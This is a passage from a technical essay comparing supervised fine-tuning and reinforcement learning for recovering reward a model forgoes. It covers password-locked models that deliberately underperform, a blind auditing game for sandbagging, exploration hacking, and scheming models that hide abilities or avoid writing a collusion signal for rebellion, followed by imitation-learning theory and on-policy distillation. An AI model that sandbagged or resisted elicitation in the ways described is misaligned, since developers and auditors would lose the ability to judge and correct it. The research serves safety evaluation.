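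$$\pi_{\text{locked}}(y \mid x) \approx \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{strong}}(y \mid x) & \text{if the prompt contains the password}\\[2pt] \pi_{\text{weak}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The poor answers came from a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned to attempt the task. Without the password, the locked model therefore makes a real but weak attempt, which matters because RL needs at least an occasional success.

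The model had four main tasks. For code, it wrote programs for problems that GPT-4 could solve. For mathematics, it worked through problems from the MATH dataset in writing. For critiques, it explained what was wrong with a faulty program, and the explanation counted as correct if its meaning was close enough to that of a reference explanation. The last task was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, which the model answered without written reasoning.

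| Task | Model with the hidden ability | Weak model it imitated | Good demonstrations needed for most of the recovery | Recovery with rewards only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Often one | Most of the gap |
| MATH | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Often one | Worse than on code |
| Critiques | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | A few, but a large gap remained | Most of the gap, from a good enough start |
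| MMLU | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred | Not reported |

Prompting alone revealed very little of the model's hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues tried adding solved examples to the MATH prompts, paraphrasing the password and using two simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's training). Only text very close to the real password raised the score. A developer who judged this model by prompting would have concluded that it was bad at mathematics.

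### Recovery from demonstrations

Without the password, the locked model solved about 3% of the MATH problems. After SFT on 512 good solutions written by GPT-4, it solved about 45%, closing nearly all of the roughly 42-point gap between its scores with and without the password.

Far fewer demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance. On the tasks with long answers, one was often enough, and 512 were not much better than four. However, the model trained on that single demonstration for 256 to 1,024 passes, so training that needs little human labor can still involve hundreds of updates. The researchers chose the number of passes that gave the best test score.

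To see why one example can have such a large effect, suppose the locked model has two ways of answering, a strong one and a weak one, and each token of a good solution is on average 1.1 times as likely under the strong way. A 200-token solution is then 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times as likely under the strong way, so an update that makes the whole solution more probable should push the model toward answering that way. If a correct multiple-choice letter is twice as likely under the strong way, about 28 letters provide the same evidence. Gradient descent doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but the result agrees with Greenblatt and colleagues' explanation for MMLU, that a single letter carries little information and is easy to memorize.

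The recovery also spread to problems that the demonstrations didn't cover. SFT on one area of MATH, such as algebra, restored performance in the other areas just as well as SFT on all of them. This usually worked even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password. A model locked on both code and mathematics solved about 30% of the mathematics problems after SFT on mathematics and nearly 28% after SFT on code alone, according to Roger's (2025) talk on these experiments, *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*.

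Such transfer greatly reduces the work SFT requires, because developers don't need demonstrations for every task. Roger warns that the transfer depends on the model being unable to guess which tasks the developers can demonstrate. A model that guessed correctly could perform well on those tasks and hold back on the rest, leaving no shortfall for training on the demonstrated tasks to correct.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on solutions from Llama-7B, a weaker model, it ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below its own hidden level. Adding more of these solutions didn't close the gap. They suggest that the locked model beat Llama-7B because it couldn't reproduce all of Llama-7B's mistakes. They also point out that the remaining gap weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic safety evaluation that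 fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. If Claude 3 had been hiding an ability beyond the earlier model's level, that training might not have revealed it.

### How much a demonstration can guarantee

In Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025), Julian Stastny and Buck Shlegeris turn this pattern into a general bound. With enough high-quality demonstrations on roughly the inputs that matter, they argue, SFT secures performance up to the level of the demonstrations or the level at which the model can imitate them, whichever is lower. In symbols,

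$$J_{\text{after}} \;\ge\; \min\left(J_{\text{demo}},\; J_{\text{imitate}}\right)$$

Here *J*demo is the demonstrator's expected reward, and *J*imitate is the expected reward the model earns when it copies the demonstrations as well as it can. If the model's abilities allow an expected reward of *J*max, the forgone reward after SFT is at most

$$J_{\max} - \min\left(J_{\text{demo}},\; J_{\text{imitate}}\right)$$

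A model that could earn a reward of 0.9 but perfectly imitates a demonstrator who earns 0.5 may still forgo 0.4. The Llama-7B experiment is an example, although the locked model did somewhat better than the bound requires.

Stastny and Shlegeris illustrate the bound with a model that may be hiding its strength at chess. Developers fine-tune it on grandmasters' moves. If it then plays worse than a grandmaster, it was probably never as strong as one. If it plays as well as one, it could still have been superhuman before fine-tuning, because the training data contain no superhuman moves to imitate.

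The inference about the weaker player is less secure than the bound itself, as the code critique results show. SFT on reference critiques written by GPT-4 left the locked model well below its score with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate them very well. SFT on critiques from its own strong policy closed almost all of the gap. An auditor who had only the GPT-4 critiques would have seen training stall and underestimated the model. The bound still holds, since *J*imitate was low, but a low *J*imitate doesn't imply a low *J*max.

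Researchers at Redwood Research recognize that a person and a model may have different best ways of doing the same task. A model that fails to copy a human hacker might succeed by breaking the problem into steps that suit a language model, but developers can't demonstrate a method they don't know about. The same difficulty arises with models that reason at length before answering, because people can't easily write thousands of tokens of reasoning in a form natural to the model.

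The bound also leaves open how many demonstrations are enough and how long to train on them. The password experiments give partial answers, with numbers low enough that the quality of the demonstrations and the model's ability to imitate them seem to be the more serious limits.

### Recovery from rewards alone

Developers who can recognize a good answer but can't write one have to rely on the model's own attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues gave each attempt a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise, and used two simple methods that repeatedly sample from the current model.

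- In expert iteration, the model attempts 640 problems once each. The 64 best attempts become demonstrations for SFT, with ties broken at random, and the improved model starts again. Fifty rounds use 32,000 attempts.
- In iterated DPO, the model attempts each of 1,100 problems twice. Where one attempt is better than the other, training makes it more probable relative to the worse one. Twelve rounds use 26,400 attempts.

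Expert iteration handles rare successes better than ordinary RL, where they produce very little gradient. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, about six of the 640 attempts are correct, and the other 58 examples in the training set are failures. A model that imitated this set exactly would succeed about 10% of the time after one round, and nearly all the demonstrations in the next round would be correct.

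Like other RL methods, expert iteration still has to find a success before it can learn from one. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, a full run of 32,000 attempts would have about a 3% chance of containing at least one success.

The results depended heavily on how bad the model's visible behavior was. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques when that behavior was good enough. Learning slowed, and sometimes stopped, as the visible behavior got worse. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained the model to draw its tokens from a fixed random distribution unless it saw the password. RL then had no good behavior to reinforce, although the model could still do the task when given the password.

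Greenblatt and colleagues attribute the poorer results on MATH to Pythia-1B being so bad at mathematics that the locked model, in imitating it, failed to find good solutions. But the locked model still got about 3% of the problems right when it picked the most probable token at each step. If it did as well when sampling, about 19 of the 64 answers it trained on in each round of expert iteration would have been correct.

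A shortage of correct answers therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses that followed weak reasoning, and reinforcing them would have made that reasoning more common. GPT-4's demonstrations mostly avoid this problem because their reasoning is usually sound too. Sampling may also have produced fewer correct answers than the 3% figure suggests.

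On critiques, training on rewards appears to have worked better than training on the reference demonstrations, which left a large gap. This is an exception to the idea that SFT leaves less reward unearned, but the setup favors RL because the researchers had created the strong critique policy using iterated DPO with a closely related reward. RL could therefore have retaught the skill as well as uncovered it.

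Adding graded rewards to RL sped up training a little but didn't change the overall pattern. On code, they eventually lowered the success rate, because the highest-scoring programs weren't always correct. Adding a short phase of SFT on a few answers from a somewhat better model helped more. RL then often reached high correctness in fewer steps, even though those answers were worse than the model's hidden ability allowed. As in the experiments of Misra and colleagues, more SFT wasn't always better. The best time to switch to RL was before SFT reached its highest score.

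These runs are weaker evidence about current RL than about RL in general. The researchers couldn't easily get PPO to work, they didn't use GRPO, and a typical RL run took about three hours on one GPU. A modern run with far more attempts could recover abilities from a lower starting point, if some of those attempts succeeded.

### One demonstration in a blind test

The researchers who tried to unlock these models already knew which ones were locked, but an auditor wouldn't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how much harder the task is without that knowledge. In the project, which involved the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were underperforming.

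Two of the models were sandbagging. Both were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that had learned to imitate a much smaller Llama model unless they received a password. Cedar held back on many kinds of task, and Oak only on Intercode CTF, a set of security challenges in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string. The other three models were harmless, although the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the blue team.

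Without training access, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. Once allowed to fine-tune, it trained four of the five, each for many passes over a single correct solution by a stronger Claude model. This raised Cedar's performance above its level with the password, and the blue team confidently identified it. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security challenges. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

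That number also shows why forgone reward is hard to measure this way. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points. Removing the lock alone can't explain the other 22 points, so the demonstration either brought out ability that the password hadn't revealed or taught the model something new about the task. A password gives a better estimate of a model's ability than ordinary prompting does, but it doesn't give the maximum.

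Harmless models improved too. Baobab, one of the three, gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after training on one solution. The small Llama model that the blue team used as a trusted reference gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. These gains are false positives for an auditor looking for sandbagging. Even with training access, the blue team got only two of the five models right. The gains may also be exaggerated, because the team kept whichever pass improved the test score most.

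The same gains suggest training slack. One worked solution can't teach a model much graduate-level science, so if Baobab scored 10 points higher after seeing one, it had probably been forgoing some reward, even though no one had trained it to hold back. Whether the loss was deliberate matters a great deal to an auditor, but it counts as forgone reward either way.

Tic-tac-toe is a cautionary exception. Many models, including harmless ones, rose to nearly 100% after a single demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves. The demonstration itself supplied the answer, as the dictionary did in the translation prompt.

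Transfer between tasks was also less reliable than in the earlier experiments. Training Cedar on one science question improved its score on the security challenges by 17 points. Training Oak on a reasoning task improved its reasoning score by 7 points but didn't improve its score on the security challenges. Oak hadn't been holding back on reasoning, so there was no holding back for that training to correct. This is close to the case Roger warned about, in which a model holds back only on tasks the developers don't demonstrate.

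Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. They recommend that developers train on the tasks they intend to test, whether or not they suspect a model. But the final game had only two sandbagging models, both from the same base model, so the results don't show how often one demonstration would be enough.

### Whether a real hidden ability would be as easy to recover

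All of these results come from locks that researchers installed by training, and the most obvious objection is that the locks are shallow. Fine-tuning often makes superficial changes that further fine-tuning can reverse, so SFT may have simply undone a change that earlier SFT had made. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, even training on the weak model's own answers slightly improved the locked model on two of the four tasks. The effect was small compared with the gains from good demonstrations, but it suggests that almost any further training could disturb some of these locks.

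To test the objection, they trained small transformers with 18 million parameters from scratch to apply a series of functions, drawn from a set of 32, to four numbers. Without the password, the models were supposed to leave the numbers unchanged for half of the functions. Some models learned the whole task first and the lock afterwards, as in the main experiments. Others learned both together from the start.

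Models locked from scratch needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same performance. In models locked afterwards, training the lock for longer also made it harder to remove. The objection is partly right, but a factor of four matters little when a handful of demonstrations is enough. It would matter more if each demonstration took an expert weeks to produce. The experiment used tiny models on an artificial task, so the factor could differ for a large language model.

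Another version of the objection is that, during locking, the models trained on thousands of good answers that followed the password. A model with an unusual talent for hacking might instead work out its solutions by general reasoning, without having seen any examples. Roger proposes testing this with a model that is good at mathematics and at Welsh but trained to be bad at mathematics in Welsh.

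The 2024 paper contains an experiment much like this. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish, using a different notation for formulas in the Spanish problems. The model never saw a good Spanish solution during locking. Training on a few such solutions still restored its performance in Spanish, and RL worked about as well as it had with an ordinary password. This answers part of the objection, although the model had seen many good solutions in English and only needed to transfer that skill to Spanish.

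A model that withholds an ability for its own reasons is harder to test than a locked model, which follows a fixed rule and doesn't respond to attempts to change it. In a post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt explain that a scheming model might influence how it generalizes from its training, and they consider their RL results especially likely to be too optimistic for that reason. But they also note that more capable models usually learn from fewer examples. They expect about 100 ideal demonstrations to close 95% of the gap on tasks as narrow as MATH, even for a schemer built like today's language models.

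Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that models trained to hold back an ability could resist RL meant to bring it out. Stastny and Shlegeris argue that holding back is easiest when the model knows exactly which behavior would earn reward and that behavior is very different from anything else it might produce. Roger's example is a secret password that AI systems have agreed to use as a signal for a rebellion. Developers might recognize the password if they saw it, but a model could avoid ever writing it, and no partly correct password would earn more reward than a random string. The film quote in Clay and colleagues' experiments posed the same difficulty when its probability was close to zero, but in Roger's example the developers can't write a demonstration because they don't know the password.

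A model that doesn't yet know what works can't reliably avoid doing it. It may stumble on a good answer while trying to give a bad one, and RL will reinforce that answer. The model could reduce this risk by always using the same mediocre method, but then neither it nor the developers would find out whether another method was better. The Redwood Research authors are therefore less worried about models that refuse to learn new skills than about models that conceal something they already know.

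## Copying an expert through a long task

In the password experiments, good demonstrations closed most of the gap, but each task needed only one program, one solution or one letter. An agent that controls a robot or repairs a large program may take thousands of steps before it receives any reward. The case that SFT itself leaves forgone reward uncorrected is strongest on these long tasks.

SFT never uses the reward. It trains a model to take the expert's next step in the situations the expert reached, which can leave a gap even when training goes well. Let π\* be the expert's policy, π̂ the trained model's policy, and *J*max the best expected reward the model's abilities allow. The forgone reward is then

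$$J_{\max} - J(\hat\pi) = \left[J_{\max} - J(\pi^*)\right] + \left[J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\right]$$

A model that imitates the expert perfectly earns the same reward, *J*(π̂) = *J*(π\*), and so forgoes any reward above the expert's level. If the imitation is imperfect, the model can also end up in situations that no demonstration covers, and it can lose most of the reward through errors too small to notice in the training loss.

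### One error in a thousand steps

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each with one right action, and the expert always takes it. The trained model gets each step wrong with a probability of 0.1%, and a single error loses the whole reward. Its success probability is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

SFT's loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the expert's action. Here it is 0.001 nats (natural-log units) per step, or about 1 nat over the sequence. Developers usually watch the average per token, and 0.001 nats looks nearly perfect even though the model fails 63% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would lower the average by only 0.0009 nats but raise the success rate to 90%.

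*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete given its accuracy on each step. If the model gets each step right with probability *p* and can't correct errors, its success rate falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

In this example the total loss still determines the reward, because the success probability is *e* to the power of minus the total loss. Harmless differences in wording break that link. Suppose that at 100 of the 1,000 steps the expert picks at random between two equally good words. Even a perfect copy of the expert now has a total loss of 69 nats, because those choices are unpredictable. The model with the 0.1% error rate has a loss of 70 nats and still earns only 0.37. A model that makes no errors, but picks the same word of each pair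 99% of the time, has a loss of 231 nats and earns the full reward. SFT would push harder on this second model, even though it has no reward left to gain. RL's expected update does not favor either of two words that earn the same reward.

The loss can be a poor guide to reward even when the expert makes no random choices. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to copy an expert controller in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walking task. They made the copying as easy as they could, with 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, a deterministic expert, and a learner of the same type as the expert. The loss on held-out demonstrations fell smoothly, but the reward swung wildly, even between one gradient update and the next.

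The swings continued even when every update used fresh demonstrations, so more data didn't remove them. Block and colleagues attribute them to random differences between training batches. These differences barely change any single action, but each action affects the next situation, so small changes grow over a long walk. Averaging the parameters over recent updates largely removed the swings. Much of the lost reward was therefore forgone rather than unattainable, since a nearly identical network could earn it.

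### Errors that lead to more errors

The calculation with a constant error rate is optimistic in one respect. A model that has made a mistake may find itself somewhere the expert never went, where its training gives it little guidance, and its next mistake becomes more likely. Researchers call this compounding error. The classic analysis is by Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let *H* be the number of steps, or horizon, *R* the most reward one attempt can earn in total, and ε the average probability of a wrong action along the expert's path. Leaving out constant factors, the reward lost in copying is at most

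$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim R\,H\,\varepsilon$$

The chance of leaving the expert's path at some point in *H* steps is at most ε*H*, and leaving it loses at most *R* in reward, so the expected loss is at most ε*HR*. If each step earns up to 1, *R* equals *H* and the bound grows with *H*².

A robot that earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, and falls permanently at its first error, comes close to this pattern. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, it forgoes about 5 of the 100 points available in 100 steps, 107 of the 500 available in 500 steps, and 368 of the 1,000 available in 1,000 steps. Lengthening the task from 100 to 1,000 steps therefore multiplies the forgone reward by about 75.

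A robot that could regain its balance would lose much less. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove that if each mistake costs at most *u* once the expert takes over, the total loss is at most *uH*ε. For a small *u* this grows only linearly. But ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches by itself, and ordinary SFT doesn't control that rate. An expert who never stumbles never demonstrates how to recover. (Their own algorithm, DAgger, asks the expert what to do in the learner's situations.)

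Learning to recover from errors could matter as much as avoiding them. If the model in the 1,000-step example learned to fix nine in ten of its errors, its success rate would rise from 37% to 90%, even if it erred just as often. Developers can include mistakes and corrections in the demonstrations, as Gandhi and colleagues did for the Countdown game, but they have to guess which mistakes the model will make.

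Sinha and colleagues found compounding error in language models on a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that mapped common words to numbers. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the accuracy of the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without written reasoning. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce a similar decline.

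Long conversations are harder in general, so Sinha and colleagues also rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the lower the accuracy on turn 100. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that reasoned before answering. The researchers suspect that next-token training causes the effect by teaching a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, including its mistakes. They didn't train models to test this, and the models tested had been through more than SFT, so the experiment is better evidence of compounding error than of its cause.

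### A bound without the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reply that long tasks need not be harder to copy. They prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, SFT leaves a gap to the expert of at most

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

- *n* is the number of complete demonstrations.
- Π is the set of policies that training can choose from, and |Π| is how many there are. Its logarithm measures how much the demonstrations have to settle.
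- δ is the chance that an unlucky sample of demonstrations breaks the bound.
- *R* is again the most reward one attempt can earn.

The horizon doesn't appear if four assumptions hold. The problem must be realizable, which means that Π contains the expert's policy. The expert must be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation. SFT must minimize the log loss, as language-model training does. The policy must share parameters across steps, as when one network chooses every action. Without sharing, each step must be learned separately, and log |Π| itself grows with *H*.

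A simpler argument for deterministic policies shows where the horizon goes. Suppose a candidate policy would disagree with the expert somewhere in a share *q* of all attempts. The chance that *n* demonstrations fail to expose it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is at most *e*^(−*qn*). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any such policy survives is at most |Π|*e*^(−*qn*). Setting this equal to δ gives

$$q = \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

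A surviving policy therefore disagrees with the expert in at most this share of attempts, and forgoes at most *R* in reward on each of them. We count each attempt with a disagreement once, however many steps it has. Unfamiliar situations don't affect the argument, because the model and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control.

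This version requires a policy that fits every demonstration exactly. Foster and colleagues show that when the fit is only approximate, using log loss keeps the result independent of the horizon, whereas counting wrong actions doesn't.

Ross and Bagnell's result still holds. It converts a given error rate per step into lost reward, while the newer bound limits the error left after a given number of demonstrations. If log(2|Π|/δ) is 100 and *R* is 1, 16,000 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000. The longer task needs a far lower error rate per step, but each of its demonstrations contains more steps to learn from. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), a single demonstration is enough to copy the expert perfectly in the example that Ross and Bagnell used to prove their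 bound tight.

For a task that gives a reward of up to 1 per step, *R* equals *H*, so the new bound grows linearly with *H* instead of quadratically. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on linear growth, even one that consults the expert during training.

The bound gives no useful number for a large language model. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so log |Π| is about 11 billion. With *R* = 1, a guarantee based on that count is uninformative below about 90 billion demonstrations. Finer measures of complexity can give tighter bounds, but the result matters mainly because the bound does not depend on the horizon.

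### Walking, an Atari game and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to copy experts on tasks of different lengths. They gave each learner the same architecture as its expert, so that it could represent the expert's policy. They also rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average was about 1 at every length.

In Walker2d, the expert was a small network trained with PPO for 500,000 steps. When the researchers extended the task from 50 steps to 500, the gap between learner and expert stayed about the same. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game with nine possible actions, the gap shrank slightly over the same range. The researchers suggest this is because a 500-step demonstration contains ten times as many examples as a 50-step one.

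In the language task, by contrast, the gap grew with *H* when the number of demonstrations was fixed. A small six-layer GPT-2-style transformer received the start of a sequence made from three kinds of bracket and had to close them in the right order, using exactly *H* symbols. Only a valid sequence earned the reward of 1. The gap also grew with *H*, but more mildly, in a task where a simulated car had to steer around obstacles.

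Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complicated, which increases log |Π|. As evidence, they report that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights rose with *H*, steeply for brackets and slightly for the car. This explanation fits the theory, but the measure is indirect. Most real tasks get more complicated as they get longer, so developers would see the gap widen whether length or complexity causes it.

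The choice of loss may partly explain why the Walker2d results were steady while Block and colleagues saw large swings in the same simulation. Block and colleagues saw those swings at 1,000 steps, using a loss that measured the distance between the learner's action and the expert's. When Foster and colleagues followed one training run at 500 steps, log loss predicted reward well, but some policies with nearly the same squared-distance loss earned very different rewards.

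Continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, are harder to copy because a learner can only approximate them, whereas it can match a discrete action exactly. The approximation errors can compound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems where a smooth, deterministic imitator's error grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the system naturally settles down after a disturbance. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in the paper's simulations. Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, so the exponential growth result doesn't apply to them directly.

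### Random experts and limited models

Most text has no single correct continuation, so a deterministic expert is a poor description of a human writer. For an expert who makes random choices, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound. Leaving out constants, it is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{R\,\log n\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the reward the expert can expect. When the square-root term dominates, halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If *R* is fixed, the bound still doesn't depend explicitly on the horizon, since σ² is at most *R*². If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon.

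Random choices between equally good words add nothing to σ² because they don't affect the reward, but learning to copy them can still take many examples. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern and the second can correct any deviation from it. A learner that has only demonstrations must learn the pattern, however many examples that takes, even though the correction alone would earn the full reward.

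Next-token training can leave a larger reward shortfall when the model can't represent the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance between the model's and the expert's distributions over whole sequences. It constructs cases with *H* steps where the best available model has a squared distance of ε² from the expert, but next-token training selects one with a squared distance of about *H*ε². If ε² is 0.0001 and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the best model earns at most 0.01 less than the expert. Over 1,000 steps, the squared distance after next-token training can reach about 0.1, which allows a shortfall of about 0.3.

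More data doesn't remove this gap. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has the same weakness in the worst case. A different kind of estimator avoids it in principle but is computationally impractical. This is among the best theoretical evidence that SFT forgoes achievable reward, because the model can represent a better policy than the one training produces.

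A small model copying a large one could lose reward in a similar way. Suppose the teacher solves half of its problems by method A and half by method B, and always succeeds. The student succeeds 95% of the time with A but only 5% with B. If it copies the teacher's choice of method, it solves 50% of the problems. It could solve 95% by always using A, so it forgoes an average reward of 0.45 per problem, even though the demonstrations contain no errors. Nearly every RL batch would include attempts with both methods, so RL would quickly make method A more common.

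### The demonstrator's ceiling

All of these bounds hold even if the expert is poor. Foster and colleagues allow π\* to be any policy, and SFT brings the model close to the reward that policy earns. If the model could earn more than that, more demonstrations of the same quality don't help, as with the locked models that stalled after copying Llama-7B.

Errors in the demonstrations lower this ceiling faster on long tasks. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert whose action at each step comes from some other distribution with probability η. They calculate how many demonstrations a learner needs to match the expert without the noise. Even if the learner knows the noise exactly and corrects for it, the number in the worst case grows in proportion to

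$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$$

This factor is roughly one divided by the chance that a demonstration has no corrupted step. Over 1,000 steps, it is 2.7 if η is 0.1%, but about 24,000 if η is 1%. Ordinary SFT does not correct for the noise, so it trains the model to reproduce the noise too.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out the intermediate results. With a nearly perfect expert, SFT learned faster than every method they compared it with. They then gave each of the expert's tokens a 20% chance of being corrupted, and corrupted every token after the first error. SFT learned nothing from more than a million interactions with this expert. If each number took one token, only about one demonstration in 1,000 would have been free of errors.

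The same result held on GSM8K. The teacher, a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, scored 59.89% at an ordinary sampling temperature and 0% at a temperature of 4, which makes sampling far more random. A smaller Gemma student trained by SFT on the noisy solutions stayed at 0%. A method that used the same noisy teacher to evaluate the student's own attempts did better than SFT, so the noisy teacher was still useful for training.

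### When RL is the stricter method

A longer task doesn't by itself favor RL. Suppose one parameter controls the log-odds of the right action at all 1,000 steps of the first example. SFT pushes on it by 0.001 at each step, or 1 in total. RL's expected push is that total times the success probability, or 0.37. The ratio between the two pushes is the same as in the two-answer calculation, so SFT still pushes harder when the demonstrations are perfect.

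With an error rate of 0.1% per step, RL has plenty to learn from, since 97% of groups of eight rollouts would contain both a success and a failure. If the error rate were 1%, the success rate would be about 0.004%, and only one group in about 2,900 would contain a success. Small errors per step therefore hurt RL too, by making success rare. SFT can first reduce those errors to the point where RL works. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT followed by RL beats methods that combine the two.

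RL corrects more forgone reward than SFT when success is already common and the model can earn more than the demonstrator. Suppose a model in the two-answer task could always be right, but only 60% of the demonstrations show the right answer. SFT then settles at 60% accuracy, so it would worsen a model that starts at 80%. RL raises accuracy from 60% to 95% in about 23 units of time, far less than it needs when success is rare.

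Developers with a checker could discard the wrong demonstrations, which would remove the ceiling in this example. Filtering works less well when rewards are graded. If the reward is a program's speed, SFT on the fastest demonstrations doesn't train the model to write programs faster than those.

Recent comparisons on the same task often favor RL. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that RL consistently outperformed SFT in legal translation. It also cites Med-RLVR, where RL scored 8 points higher than SFT on medical multiple-choice questions unlike those in training. *RLSR* (2025) reports an advantage for RL in following instructions. These results fit the prediction, but they compare final scores without establishing the best score each model could have reached. RL's advantage on unfamiliar questions may also reflect better generalization rather than less forgone reward.

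Clay and colleagues' film quote is a cleaner case, because any of their models could write it. SFT on data that contained the quote only a fifth of the time left Qwen3-8B well short of a perfect score, and RL raised the score the rest of the way.

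## Token-by-token feedback on the model's own attempts

SFT and on-policy RL differ in two ways. SFT gives feedback on every token of text that someone else wrote, while RL gives one score to a whole attempt that the model wrote itself. Either difference could explain why RL fully succeeded on the film quote, or why SFT improved a model that RL couldn't. On-policy distillation helps separate the two differences because the model in training, called the student, writes the attempts, and another model, the teacher, scores each token.

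| | One score per answer | Feedback on every token |
|---|---|---|
| Text from outside the model | DPO on a fixed set of ranked answers | SFT on demonstrations |
| The model's own rollouts | On-policy RL, such as GRPO | On-policy distillation |

Thinking Machines compares the three methods other than DPO. The password experiments used DPO with fresh attempts, but DPO belongs in the top left cell when the ranked answers come from a fixed collection.

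Comparing RL with on-policy distillation mostly shows the effect of denser feedback, and comparing SFT with on-policy distillation mostly shows the effect of where the text comes from. Other differences also affect both comparisons. A teacher that can do the task supplies information that a pass-or-fail checker lacks, and on-policy distillation usually measures disagreement with the teacher differently from SFT.

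### The algorithm

In the version that Thinking Machines describes, each training step reuses most of the machinery of RL.

1. The student writes a rollout, and the training program records the log-probability the student gave each token.
2. The teacher reads the rollout without writing anything. For each token, it computes the log-probability it would have given that token after the same preceding text.
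3. The program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The difference is the token's advantage, which GRPO would have calculated from the reward for the whole attempt.
4. An ordinary RL update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is −3.9. If the student gives it 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is 2.2. The average advantage over the tokens the student might pick is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Reverse KL averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over the student's choices, while forward KL averages it over the teacher's.

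The procedure needs no answer key and can score an unfinished rollout. Thinking Machines illustrates it with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

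### Six tokens at 10% each

Suppose the right answer has six tokens, and the student gives each one a probability of 10% when the earlier ones are right. The student then writes the whole answer about once in a million attempts. If each token's log-odds is a separate parameter, RL with a reward for the complete answer gives each parameter an expected gradient of only 0.0000009.

To find the push from a teacher, treat each position as a choice between the right token and one wrong token. If the student gives the right token a probability of *p* and the teacher gives it *q*, the expected push from reverse KL is

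$$p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{p} - \log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.99, this is 0.61 for the first token, about 680,000 times the push from RL. A checker that gave a reward of 1 for the right first token would produce a push of 0.09. Scoring the token immediately therefore accounts for a factor of 100,000, and the size of the teacher's scores accounts for the remaining factor of 6.8.

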